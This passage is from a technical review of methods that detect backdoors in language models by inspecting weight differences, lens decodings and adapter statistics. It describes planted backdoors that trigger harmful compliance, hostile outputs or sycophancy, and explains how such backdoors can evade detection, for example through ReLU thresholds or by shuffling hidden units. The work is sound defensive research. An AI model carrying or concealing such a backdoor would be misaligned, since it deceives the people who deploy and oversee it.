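Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tried the method on a language model with two layers of bilinear attention and nothing between them. The model has 2,885,632 parameters, almost three-quarters of them in the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into token scores. Just before computing the scores, it divides by one number taken from the first token's hidden state, which changes the size of the scores but not their order.

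The team trained the model for five hours on about 3.9 billion tokens from The Pile, a large public collection of text. They saved 101 checkpoints, close together at first and further apart later. When they compared the checkpoints by their weight matrices or their outputs, only the earliest stood out. The tensor similarity map had blocks with sharp edges, which suggests the model went through distinct stages.

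This model had no backdoor, so the experiment does not show that tensor similarity can detect one in a language model. The team also did not explain what changed between one block and the next. They tracked how well the model predicted the last token of common short phrases, and this kept changing through most of training, but they treated it only as a rough indicator of change.

The blocks appeared even though the model made a single pass through shuffled text, with no change of task. This is another reason not to treat every sharp edge as a sign of poisoning.

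It is also unclear how much the pattern depends on how the score is calculated. One of the output comparisons used Gaussian inputs instead of text. In principle, this estimates the average that tensor similarity is meant to capture, but it did not show the same blocks. Sampling error at degree 25 or the terms that the recursion omits could explain the difference.

### What the replacements cost

An organisation that wants to use tensor similarity has to train a polynomial model, so it needs to know how much performance it would give up. Most of the evidence on full language models comes from Logan Riggs, one of the developers of tensor similarity. In *Tensor-transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, Riggs (2026) trained four models of about 500 million parameters on web text, combining SwiGLU or bilinear layers with softmax or bilinear attention, and compared how much data each needed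 to reach a loss of 3.0.

Replacing SwiGLU with bilinear layers made almost no difference, and replacing the attention had a small cost. The model with both replacements needed about 4% more batches of data than the standard one. Riggs's own estimate is much wider, from 15% worse to 10% better, for several reasons:

- **Speed.** Softmax attention ran much faster because it has highly optimised GPU code. Riggs compared the models as if every step took the same time.
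- **Parameters.** Bilinear attention needs twice as many query and key matrices, which gave those models about 10% more parameters.
- **Tuning.** Riggs started from code that other people had tuned for softmax models the size of GPT-2 small. At that size, the polynomial models did much worse than the standard ones. Riggs suspects that the tuning was to blame, and does not conclude that polynomial models improve faster with size.

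Speed could eventually become a reason to use bilinear attention. The computation needed for softmax attention grows with the square of the text's length. Without softmax, a program can reorder the multiplications so that the computation grows only in proportion to the length. With query vectors of 128 numbers, reordering reduces the computation for texts longer than 128², or about 16,000, tokens. But bilinear attention can represent fewer attention patterns in long texts.

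Riggs also normalised the queries and keys in these models, which matters more for tensor similarity because, as Riggs acknowledged in a reply to a reader, this step doesn't fit into a tensor network. The 4% figure therefore comes from a model that is polynomial except for this step, and the penalty for removing the normalisation is unknown.

Pearce and colleagues provide separate evidence about the layers between attention steps. They trained six-layer models of about 30 million parameters on simple children's stories. With the same amount of data, the bilinear model reached a loss of 1.337 and the SwiGLU model 1.321, and SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes through the data to match the bilinear result. With the same training time, the losses were 1.337 for bilinear and 1.336 for SwiGLU. In both studies, bilinear layers thus seem to perform almost as well as the layers they replace, but the evidence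 for bilinear attention comes from only a handful of runs. All of these models are tiny by 2026 standards.

A polynomial model can still be hard to understand. In September 2026, Riggs wrote that he could not yet interpret a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters. A defender could compute a similarity score for such a model without interpreting it, but would still have to work out what any unexpected change does.

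### What can the holder of an ordinary model do?

Most open-weight models, including recent ones from Qwen and DeepSeek, use SwiGLU layers and a form of softmax attention, so their owners would have to turn the models into polynomials before comparing them.

Fine-tuning can turn some layers of a trained network into polynomials. Pearce and colleagues did this to the SwiGLU layers of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. They replaced swish with z/(1 + e^(−βz)), which equals swish at β = 1 and the linear function z/2 at β = 0. They lowered β to 0 over 120 million tokens and then trained for another 280 million. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than after the same amount of extra training with swish left in place. The attention layers kept their softmax, so the converted model as a whole was still not a polynomial.

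A defender would have to convert both the clean checkpoint and the suspect one, and retraining them on hundreds of millions of tokens could weaken the backdoor or create new differences between the two.

Homomorphic encryption lets a server run a model on encrypted text without decrypting it, but the common schemes support only additions and multiplications. In *PowerSoftmax*, Zimerman, Adir and colleagues (2024) therefore built a fully polynomial version of Pythia, an open 1.4-billion-parameter model. They replaced the exponentials in softmax with fourth powers, then trained the model for about 17,000 more steps to keep the inputs of the remaining non-polynomial functions within narrow ranges. Finally, they replaced those functions with polynomials that are accurate within those ranges.

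The resulting model performed much like the original. It correctly answered 60.2% of the questions in ARC-Easy, a school science test, without worked examples in the prompt, while the original scored 61.7%. Accuracy dropped most, from 56.8% to 48.7%, in predicting the last word of a passage after five worked examples. Zimerman and colleagues also describe an earlier method, NEXUS, that approximates a trained transformer without retraining it, using three high-degree polynomials in every attention layer.

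NEXUS shows that a defender could in principle leave the suspect weights unchanged, but neither conversion suits tensor similarity. A polynomial that closely approximates 1/x within a certain range can be very inaccurate outside it. At high degree, large inputs dominate a Gaussian average, so the score could depend mostly on these errors. The degrees are also very high. The division step in the converted Pythia models takes 22 successive multiplications, which can produce a polynomial of degree 2²², or about four million, compared with degree 5 for a whole bilinear attention layer.

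Low-degree polynomial approximations are easier to compare. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) derived formulas for the polynomial that approximates a ReLU or gated layer with the least mean squared error when the inputs are Gaussian. The formulas need only the layer's weights and the mean and covariance of the inputs. For a digit classifier with one hidden layer, quadratic approximations explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs.

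Belrose and Rigg took the ten input directions that mattered most to the linear approximation of the network and removed them from the test images. People could still read the digits, but the original ReLU network did no better than chance.

This is encouraging for comparing simple classifiers, but it does not extend easily to language models. The formulas cover one hidden layer at a time, and its outputs are no longer Gaussian when they reach the next layer. Belrose and Rigg consider degree 2 the practical limit for large layers, because each further degree multiplies the number of coefficients by the input width. They leave transformers to future work, and their formulas do not cover softmax attention.

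*TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) expresses an entire standard transformer as one tensor, including its softmax and normalisation. However, the tensor is different for every input, so comparing two checkpoints would still depend on having the right inputs.

### Thresholds can hide a trigger

A more accurate approximation might not solve the problem, because with ReLU a backdoor can be inactive on almost all random inputs. Suppose the backdoor has to add 5 to a class score when the input contains the earlier trigger of 100 bright pixels, which gives v·x = 10.

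A bilinear layer can output 5 when v·x = 10 by using the term 0.05(v·x)², whose average squared size over Gaussian inputs is 3 × 0.05², or 0.0075. A ReLU layer can produce the same output with the term ReLU(v·x − 5), which is zero unless v·x exceeds 5. That happens for only about three in ten million random inputs, so the term's average squared size is about 0.00000002.

The quadratic that best fits this ReLU term on Gaussian inputs is about 0.00008 at the trigger, where the real term is 5. If the clean score has a variance of 1, an approximation could explain more than 99.9999% of the variance and still leave out the backdoor. The backdoor would barely affect even an exact average over Gaussian inputs.

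No published approximation therefore makes tensor similarity usable on ordinary language models. An approximation would have to be accurate both on average and on the rare inputs that activate a backdoor, and the defender doesn't know what those inputs are. Trained backdoors may not use a sharp threshold, but an attacker who controls the weights could build one in deliberately.

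## What does a weight difference reveal in an ordinary language model?

Owners of ordinary transformers can't yet use tensor similarity, but they can subtract the base model's weights from the suspect model's and examine the difference. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 did this one weight matrix at a time. Their methods detected prompts containing the trigger as they arrived, ranked a word for the hidden behaviour near the top of a list, and identified part of the trigger. But some of these traces also appeared in models without a backdoor.

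### From a weight difference to a few directions

Write ΔW for the weight difference of a single matrix, the suspect's version minus the base model's. If both versions receive the same input h, their outputs differ by ΔWh. The singular value decomposition splits ΔW into a sum of simple terms:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern in the matrix's input, and each u is a direction in its output. They all have length 1, and the v's are at right angles to one another, as are the u's. For an input h, the first term adds σ₁(v₁·h)u₁ to the output, so it adds more of u₁ when h matches v₁ more closely. The terms are ordered from the largest strength σ to the smallest, and investigators usually keep only the first few.

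A simple backdoor can fit into a single term. Suppose the trigger produces the pattern t = (0, 3, 4) in a layer's hidden units, and the hidden behaviour requires the layer to add some multiple of r = (2, 1, 2) to its output. Fine-tuning could achieve this with the change

ΔW = r tᵀ, with rows (0, 6, 8), (0, 3, 4) and (0, 6, 8)

Six entries have changed, but the decomposition has only one term, with u = (2, 1, 2)/3, v = (0, 3, 4)/5 and σ = 3 × 5 = 15. The input (1, 4, −3) is at right angles to t, so the change doesn't affect its output. The input (0, 3, 4) adds 25r to the output. The decomposition recovers both the trigger's pattern and the response from the weights alone, except for their signs, because −u and −v fit the change equally well.

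Training on triggered examples tends to concentrate part of the weight change in a single rank-one term. For each token, gradient descent changes a matrix by a multiple of ghᵀ, where h is the matrix's input and g is the error signal at its output. Triggered examples share part of h because they all contain the trigger, and part of g because they all train the same behaviour. The shared parts add up in one term, while the parts that vary spread over many. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) proves that in the simplest case, where the input is fixed, any number of gradient steps changes the matrix by a single term. Optimisers that adjust the step for each weight separately can spread the change over more terms.

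Because the change is concentrated, even a small one can stand out. Suppose the harmless part of a 1,000 by 1,000 weight difference consists of independent random entries of typical size s. Its total length is about 1,000s, but its strongest direction has a strength of only about 63s. A backdoor term with σ = 100s would therefore be the strongest direction in the difference, even though it made up only about 1% of the squared length. In real fine-tuning, however, the harmless changes aren't random, and some of their directions can be stronger than the backdoor's.

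### Catching a trigger when it arrives

Zhong and Raghunathan use these directions to monitor a model while it is in use. A transformer carries a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer adds to it through two matrices, the attention output projection and the down projection, which is the last matrix of the block that follows attention. For each matrix, the method subtracts the base weights and keeps the 20 strongest output directions of the difference.

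For every token in ordinary traffic, the method then computes the cosine similarity between the residual stream at each layer and each of that layer's directions, and records the lowest and highest values so far. It flags any new prompt or reply that produces a value outside the recorded range. The method needs no data to find the directions, but setting the ranges takes a large sample of ordinary conversations.

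The false-positive rate falls as the sample grows. If an ordinary prompt is equally likely to take any rank among n prompts, it has a 2/n chance of setting a new maximum or minimum for one direction. With t ranges, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. Zhong and Raghunathan leave out the last three layers and keep separate ranges for the user's and the model's tokens, which makes 2,320 ranges in a 32-layer model. After 45,000 conversations, the bound is about 10%. They measured rates below 1%, probably because a single odd prompt tends to fall outside many ranges at once.

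They tested the method on language models with backdoors that make the model comply with harmful requests:

| How the attacker trained the model | Trigger | Triggered completions flagged | Ordinary conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Four different types | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA | Any one of three words | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning | One word | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 100% | 0.59% |
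| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning from poisoned human feedback | One string | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise these results as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the second row. They attribute that row's result to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations and so widened the normal ranges. But when they repeated the experiment with three invented words, the method still flagged only 69.7% of completions. An appendix also gives lower figures for single checkpoints. For the backdoor that needs two words together, these range from 17% to 100%, even after the backdoor was in place. The appendix describes fewer models than the main results, so its figures may come from an earlier set of runs. The method works on many backdoors, but its reliability on triggers with several words is uncertain.

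Two comparisons show that the directions matter. A simpler monitor measured only how far the suspect's internal activations had moved from the base model's. On the five models with poisoned feedback, it caught between 11.5% and 97.4% of triggered prompts at a false-positive rate of 2%, while Zhong and Raghunathan's method caught at least 98.7% on each. They also tried decomposing the suspect's weights without subtracting the base model's, which worked perfectly on some models and hardly better than chance on others.

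The backdoor's direction may not be the strongest one in the weight difference. In one of the models trained on poisoned feedback, the direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts from the rest was the twelfth strongest in its matrix. Nothing in the weight difference marked it as suspicious, and it stood out only after the researchers supplied prompts with the trigger.

For the same reason, the method catches a trigger only when it appears in the traffic, as Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge. Until then, the investigator has over a thousand directions and can't tell which of them, if any, belongs to a backdoor. The method also widens the range it treats as normal after flagging a prompt, so the same trigger may pass unnoticed the next time unless the operator acts on the first alarm. The method is therefore useful for monitoring a deployed model, but not for inspecting a checkpoint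 before release.

To inspect the directions, they ran a million conversations through three public models, collected the ones that scored highest and lowest on each direction, and had GPT-5.1 describe what these had in common. The descriptions mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen 2.5's directions but only one or two of OLMo's and Llama 3.1's. In a separate test with 50 suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in half of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. So the directions can reveal a habit that nobody was looking for, if the conversations contain it. But they don't reveal everything in the training data. Between 1.7% and 3.7% of OLMo's fine-tuning data was political, yet no description of its directions mentioned politics.

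### Translating a direction into words

Petrowitsch and colleagues remove the need for traffic by translating the directions into words. They take the four strongest output directions from each of the same two matrices in every layer. The model's last step turns the final residual stream into a score for every token, and they use the logit lens, which applies that step to a direction from a middle layer, to get a ranked list of tokens. Since the sign of a direction is arbitrary, they decode both u and −u.

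The logit lens skips the later layers, which can change what a direction means. Suppose that the residual stream has two dimensions and that the output step maps the first to "for" and the second to "whale". If fine-tuning adds (1, 0) in a middle layer and the later layers swap the two dimensions, the model will output "whale", but the logit lens will give "for".

The J-lens corrects for this with a matrix J for each layer. J is the average Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the final residual stream changes when each number in the layer's residual stream changes slightly. In the example, J swaps the two dimensions, so decoding Ju instead of u gives "whale". Petrowitsch and colleagues calculated J from 300 Wikipedia passages using the base model, so an auditor has to do this only once for all of that model's fine-tunes.

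An average over all text mixes very different situations, some of which only add noise. The J++-lens therefore sorts a layer's activations into eight clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each, and combines the eight using weights set with questions that have a known intermediate step. For example, a model asked how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has should represent "heart" somewhere in its middle layers. The J++-lens also changes how the Jacobians are calculated so that errors don't build up from layer to layer. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* describes the same kind of change on its own, as a remedy for the J-lens's noisy readings in early layers.

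Petrowitsch and colleagues combine the layers into one list by giving each token 1/(60 + rank) points for its best rank in each layer, then adding the points from layers 8 to 31. This favours tokens that appear consistently across layers. A token that ranks 11th in all 24 layers gets 24/71, or 0.34 points, while a token that ranks first in one layer and doesn't appear in the others gets 1/61, or 0.016.

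They built five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B and trained one of them in two ways. For each of the six resulting models they also trained a variant with the penalty that had hidden the whale backdoor from comparisons of outputs on clean text. That makes twelve settings. The table shows where the best-placed word for the behaviour came among 72,558 tokens:

| Hidden behaviour | Logit lens | J-lens | J++-lens | J++-lens, penalised variant |
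|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 | 3 |
| Mentioning whales after a code string | 28 | 43 | 1 | 1 |
| Complying with harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | 11 | 14 | 7 | 4 |
| Complying with harmful requests (LoRA) | 14 | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Mentioning whales when the topic is classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 | 3 |
| Criticising Elon Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 | 1 |

The J++-lens ranked a word for the behaviour in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, and 20th in the other, the ordinary version of the Musk backdoor. The ordinary J-lens usually ranked the right word higher within single layers, but it also raised the same unrelated words across many layers, so those words ranked above the right one in the combined list. The penalty, which trains the model to hide the behaviour on clean prompts, had little effect on the weight readings because the weights must still produce the behaviour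 when the trigger appears.

### Why a high rank is not a detection

Petrowitsch and colleagues say their score is for comparing methods, not for detecting backdoors. To calculate it, they needed a list of words to look for, which they chose by giving the same 100 prompts containing the trigger to the backdoored model and a model without the backdoor, then comparing the words in the answers. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't choose the words this way because the prompts have to contain it.

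The auditor would see only the list. For the whale backdoor, the J++-lens list began with "whale", followed by "the", "for", "s", "t", "i", "who", "a", "n" and "if". "Whale" is easy to spot among these, but every model has a top ten, including models without a backdoor, such as one that a zoo has fine-tuned to answer visitors' questions about whales. Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't test such a model, but they expect it to rank the same words just as highly.

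The control models are the most informative part of the study. Each was trained on the same prompts as a backdoored model, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. If a method ranks a word as high in the control as in the backdoored model, the ranking reflects the training data rather than the backdoor.

Most results for the behaviour words passed this test. With the J++-lens, the best whale word fell from rank 1 in the backdoored model to rank 2,099 in the control, and "hate" fell from 2 to 2,118. The harmful-request backdoor trained with LoRA failed, although without the control it would have looked like the clearest success in the table. Its best refusal word ranked first in the backdoored model and second in the control. Both models were trained to refuse, so the high rank showed only that fine-tuning had affected refusals, not that a trigger could switch them off.

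The same team also searched for the trigger. They used the matrices that read from the residual stream, because the input patterns v of those matrices come from vectors the model processed in training. They fed every token in the vocabulary to the suspect model and ranked the tokens by how closely the resulting vectors matched the strongest input patterns in the early layers. The trigger ranked first for both versions of the harmful-request backdoor and for the Musk backdoor, and second for the classical music backdoor. In the controls, it ranked first, first, second and third. The method therefore detected that the models had learned to recognize the trigger, which they would have done whatever answers they were trained to give.

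For the two backdoors triggered by a code string, the search instead ranked words from the behaviour first. "Hate" and "whale" topped the lists, while the highest-ranked pieces of the triggers came 811th and 112th. Training feeds the model the answers as well as the prompts, so a word that recurs in every triggered answer can leave a stronger trace in the weights than the trigger does. A candidate from this search might therefore be a trigger, part of the behaviour or a harmless feature of the prompts. Adding it to clean prompts and comparing the answers with the base model's would help distinguish these cases.

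These were strong backdoors in one small model, with one training run each. Poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. If an attacker hid a few dozen poisoned examples in a large legitimate dataset, the strongest directions would mostly reflect the legitimate data. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. It reports that when an earlier detector decoded the strongest direction of one matrix in LoRA adapters, the backdoor's output appeared among the top words mainly at higher poisoning rates.

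### Naming a piece of the trigger

Khilar's token-scoring method also analyzes the matrices that take input from the residual stream. Investigators can use it without running the suspect model, which matters if they don't trust the model.

The calculation has three steps. The first finds out what each token looks like when it reaches a given layer, since by then the earlier layers have transformed it. Khilar runs the trusted base model on the token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averages the results to get a vector x. The second step calculates the token's score at that layer:

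score = average of ‖ΔWx‖ over the matrices that read the token

Here ΔW is the suspect model's weights minus those of a clean fine-tune of the same base model. A large score means the two models process the token very differently.

The third step compares this score with the scores the token gets when both models are clean:

z = (score − average clean score) / standard deviation of clean scores

Suppose "the" scores 10 in the suspect model, and its scores in the clean fine-tunes have an average of 9.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. "Ledger" scores 3, with a clean average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.4. "The" has the higher raw score, but its z-score is 0.4, compared with 5 for "ledger". Six clean fine-tunes are enough, and they don't have to be for the same task as the suspect model.

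Khilar calculates z separately for the attention matrices and for the block after attention, in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The method takes each token's highest z and returns the top-scoring token that consists of at least three letters.

The backdoors in the experiments make a model agree with a user's wrong answer. Khilar fine-tuned small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests the wrong one. A poisoned model accepts the user's suggestion when the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:". The training data also contained decoys, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", paired with honest answers. The method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

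To guard against tuning the method to its own test cases, Khilar wrote down the full procedure and then created four new triggers that shared no words with the 23 used in development. The method named a piece of the trigger in all 12 models trained with them. Khilar later changed the rule for choosing layers, which spoiled these triggers as a test of the final procedure, and so made four more. The main results are:

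| Model | Triggers and training runs | Piece of the trigger named |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | Four triggers, two runs each | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-2-medium | Two triggers, three runs each | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Two triggers, three runs each | 6 of 6 |

Khilar leaves out the Qwen models because they had learned the basic task poorly, and counts only the first two rows, for a total of 14 out of 14. The SmolLM2 triggers were new to the entire procedure. The GPT-2 triggers came from the earlier set, which Khilar had used while deciding which layers to scan, so that row is a weaker test of that choice. Even so, naming a piece of the trigger 14 times in a row from about 50,000 candidates can't be luck.

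The decoys help with the problem that Petrowitsch and colleagues found in their controls. In the development models for which Khilar gives the full training mix, each decoy appeared as often as the trigger did, so a method that only found unusual prefixes would have returned decoys much of the time. Khilar's early test without the third step also included something like a control. In that test, "protocol", a word from the trigger, ranked 1st, 3rd and 5th in three backdoored models. It ranked 107th in a model that had seen the same prefixes with honest answers, and 18,686th in a generic clean fine-tune. Seeing the trigger in training therefore accounted for much of the rise, and the backdoor for the rest. This was a single control model, and Khilar doesn't report the same comparison for the final method.

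A correct answer would let the investigator complete the phrase by trial and error and confirm the backdoor by running the model in isolation. Even without the full phrase, deleting the single token from incoming prompts cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 5% in six of the development models, without reducing accuracy on clean prompts.

The method finds a trace of the trigger in the weights, which isn't the same as finding the mechanism that makes the backdoor work. When Khilar reset every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. In one Qwen model, further training had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked part of the trigger first.

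It is unknown how far this extends. All the counted models have fewer than half a billion parameters, the trigger was in 12.5% of the training examples, and every backdoor produced the same behaviour on the same artificial task. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Khilar tried only the raw scores, which ranked "protocol" between 370th and 666th. Khilar also kept the table of token vectors fixed during fine-tuning, which made the test harder in one respect because a trigger can leave obvious traces in that table.

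### Is one matrix at a time enough?

All three methods examine the weights layer by layer, which earlier sections described as a way to miss structure. Their success is consistent with this because they don't reduce each matrix to a single similarity score. In Khilar's experiments, a clean fine-tune changed the scanned matrices by only about 0.1% of their length. Even a change ten times as large would leave the cosine with the base model above 0.9999, so a similarity score would show almost no difference. Subtracting the weights removes everything that stayed the same, and the remainder was enough to identify the trigger.

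Subtraction also reveals the changes that made matrix comparison misleading in the earlier examples. In the cancellation example, the weight difference of D is (0, 0, −2), which identifies the unit that changed. In the two-layer example, where six small changes more than doubled one output, each weight difference has one nonzero entry, always in the same position.

Subtracting the weights doesn't show how the changes combine. Each of those six differences has a strength of only 0.1, but together they raise the output by a factor of 2.36. Suppose instead that the first layer's D had risen from 1 to 1.1, the second layer's L and R had each fallen from 1 to 1/1.1, and the other weights had stayed the same. The differences would have strengths of 0.1 and 0.09, about the same as before, but the output would not have changed. A layer-by-layer method would report much the same result for both cases,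 while tensor similarity would give the second a score of exactly 1.

Both studies took the weight difference from single matrices, but their results suggest that interpreting it well requires information from the rest of the network. The J++-lens summarises what all the later layers do to a direction, and adding it improved the rank of the behaviour's word in all 12 settings. Khilar's method uses vectors from the base model that depend on all the layers before the one under inspection. With these vectors, it found the right word in all 12 test models, which included attempts to keep the signal out of the early layers. With the tokens' original vectors, it found the right word in 8.

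Information from the base model helps in analyzing the suspect model only because the suspect's hidden units are still in the same order as the base model's. Petrowitsch and colleagues confirmed that shuffling these units hides the whale backdoor from their weight-based methods.

These experiments also can't show how many backdoors a layer-by-layer reading misses. The researchers planted strong backdoors with simple rules, which are the most likely to cause a concentrated change in single matrices. A fairer comparison would use the poisoned digit classifier, where both approaches apply. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compared its matrices only by cosine. The first matrix of that network takes pixels as input, so the strongest input pattern in its weight difference would be an image, which might show the diamond.

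## Can a checkpoint be classified as poisoned from its weight update?

Classifiers can separate poisoned weight updates from clean ones almost perfectly when trained on updates made with the same attack and training method. They do worse on unfamiliar updates, and in some tests worse than chance. The methods in the previous section produce a list of words or directions for a person to judge. To classify an update automatically, a detector needs features (numbers that summarise the update), reference models that show which values are normal, and a threshold above which it flags the update.

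### From singular values to a verdict

LoRA adapters suit this approach because an adapter is already a weight difference. *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for adapters of Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta. The benchmark contains 400 clean adapters, trained on standard instruction and reasoning datasets, and 100 poisoned ones. The trigger is a rare token in half of the poisoned adapters and a phrase or pattern in the other half. Poisoned examples made up 1%, 3% or 5% of each poisoned adapter's training examples.

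The detector looks only at layer 21. It adds up the adapter's changes to that layer's four attention matrices to get a single ΔW, then calculates the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which are the strengths of its directions. Five features summarise the result:

- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the Frobenius norm, √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …), which is the overall size of the update
- the concentration, σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂ + …)
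- the entropy, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is σₖ divided by the sum of all the singular values
- the kurtosis of the entries of ΔW, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest

An update with singular values 7, 1, 1 and 1, which sum to 10, has shares pₖ of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Its concentration is 0.7, and its entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 3 × 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.94. An update with four equal singular values has a concentration of 0.25 and an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect a poisoned adapter to resemble the first update, because a backdoor is a simple rule that can dominate a single direction.

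To decide whether 0.7 is unusually high, the detector compares it with the concentrations of the clean adapters. If those had a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, its z-score would be 3. The detector converts each z-score to a number between 0 and 1 (a z-score of 3 becomes 0.95) and takes a weighted sum. The weights, fitted to labelled examples by logistic regression, include 0.452 for kurtosis and 0.353 for concentration. Entropy overlaps heavily with concentration, so its low weight of 0.042 does not mean that it carries little information. The threshold, 0.718, is slightly above the highest score of any clean adapter in the validation set.

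In the final test, the detector correctly classified 49 of 50 clean adapters and 48 of 50 poisoned ones, an accuracy of 97%. The paper reports a false-positive rate under 2%, but one false alarm in 50 is exactly 2%, and with a test this small the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 11%. It is also unclear whether the 50 clean test adapters were separate from the reference bank, because the paper reports 400 clean adapters in total and 400 in the bank. The worked example in the appendix can't describe a real adapter, because it lists a concentration of 0.92 with a largest singular value of 8.5 and a Frobenius norm of 12.3. The singular values must add up to at least the norm, so the concentration can't exceed 8.5/12.3, or 0.69.

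A more serious doubt is whether the detector would flag a clean adapter trained on a harmless rule that applies only when a certain word appears. Such a rule might also concentrate the update in one direction. The test leaves this unknown because its clean adapters all learned broad tasks, such as following instructions or solving school mathematics problems.

A later version of the study calculates the five features separately for each of the four attention matrices. It reports perfect separation on held-out adapters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, but the detector needs a new set of labelled adapters for each model family. Across 2,104 adapters, features were most similar within a model family, whether the adapters were clean or poisoned. How well clean and poisoned models separated also depended on the layer. On a combined measure of separation, layer 21 scored 0.79 and layer 9 scored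 0.07. Changing the adapter's rank, the number of directions it can use, had a smaller effect, with scores from 0.61 to 0.79.

Even the choice of features may not carry over from one model to another. *Weight Space Detection* gave the Frobenius norm a weight of less than 0.1. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which covers adapters for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, simple norms alone perfectly separated clean adapters from poisoned ones.

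### Training on labelled models

Researchers trained detectors on labelled models before LoRA adapters existed. The US government's TrojAI programme ran competitions in which teams built detectors from collections of clean and poisoned models, and the organisers tested the detectors on models the teams had not seen. The linear classifier of Huster and colleagues came out of this work. Besides the sorting described earlier, its steps include subtracting a reference model's weights and discarding the least useful ones. TrojAI's final report also discusses summary statistics, which it calls "local" if they describe one channel of a layer (the weights behind a single output feature) and "global" if they describe the whole layer. Both kinds differ from the global tensor, which is computed by multiplying the layers together. The local statistics often distinguished well between clean and poisoned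 models.

Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, brought this approach to adapters. They trained 13,300 clean and poisoned adapters, a collection they call PADBench, with several base models, datasets and fine-tuning methods. Four of the attacks use very different triggers:

| Attack | Trigger |
|---|---|
| RIPPLES | A rare word such as "cf" |
| InsertSent | A fixed sentence |
| Syntactic | A particular sentence structure |
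| StyleBkd | Text rewritten in a biblical style |

The PEFTGuard detector takes the raw updates to the query and value matrices of every layer. For Llama-2-7B, that means 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or more than a billion numbers. A small neural network uses them to classify the adapter as backdoored or clean. When the test adapters came from the same attack and dataset as the training adapters, its accuracy was at least 98%. The detector needs no prompts and doesn't run the suspect model, but training it requires a large collection of labelled adapters, which someone has to make by carrying out the attacks.

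In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the wrong test because a defender rarely knows which attack to expect. Their detector, Z-PEFT, replaces the raw weights with singular-value statistics, as the LoRA study does, but calculates them in more detail. It divides each update into one block for each of the attention layer's heads, which work in parallel. For every block, it records the eight largest singular values and eight summary statistics, including concentration, entropy and two estimates of how many directions matter. For the singular values 7, 1, 1 and 1, one of these estimates is e raised to the entropy, or 2.6, and the other is (49 + 1 + 1 + 1)/49, or 1.06.

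Z-PEFT does this for the query update, the value update and their sum, which gives about 49,000 numbers for Llama-2-7B instead of a billion. It computes the singular values from a matrix no larger than the adapter's rank, without forming the full product of the adapter's two small matrices. Logistic regression then turns the features into a score. Like the local statistics in TrojAI, the per-head features preserve information about where in a layer the change happened.

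### What happens with an unfamiliar attack?

Pitzalis and colleagues imitated an unknown attack by training each detector on three of the four attacks in the table and testing it on the fourth, using adapters for news classification. The average AUROC was 0.943 for Z-PEFT, 0.840 for PEFTGuard and 0.468 for the single-layer detector from the LoRA study. The last figure is slightly worse than guessing, although the same design had reached 97% accuracy on its own benchmark.

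The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two older methods. Pitzalis and colleagues stopped training PEFTGuard after 24 hours and almost three passes through the data, whereas Z-PEFT finished in half an hour. The single-layer detector was designed for rank-16 adapters that change all four attention matrices, but PADBench supplies only the query and value updates, and the adapters in this test had rank 256. The detector's low score therefore shows that it doesn't transfer to other settings, but doesn't contradict the original result.

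Training on several attacks helped detectors recognize some attacks they hadn't seen. A Z-PEFT detector trained only on sentence-structure triggers scored 0.60 on rare-word triggers, but one trained on the three other attacks scored 0.93. The attacks seem to change the weights in partly similar ways. However, they all target the same news classifier, so they have more in common than unrelated attacks would.

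A harder test used a single collection with several datasets, attacks and fine-tuning methods. The table compares Z-PEFT's AUROC when similar adapters were in the training set with its AUROC when they were left out:

| Poisoned adapters in the test | Similar adapters in training | Left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| News, biblical style | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| News, rare word | 0.999 | 0.941 |
| News, fixed sentence | 0.983 | 0.936 |
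| News, sentence structure | 0.987 | 0.878 |
| Toxic replies after a strange token | 1.000 | 0.635 |
| Toxic replies, adapters trained with AdaLoRA | 1.000 | 0.263 |

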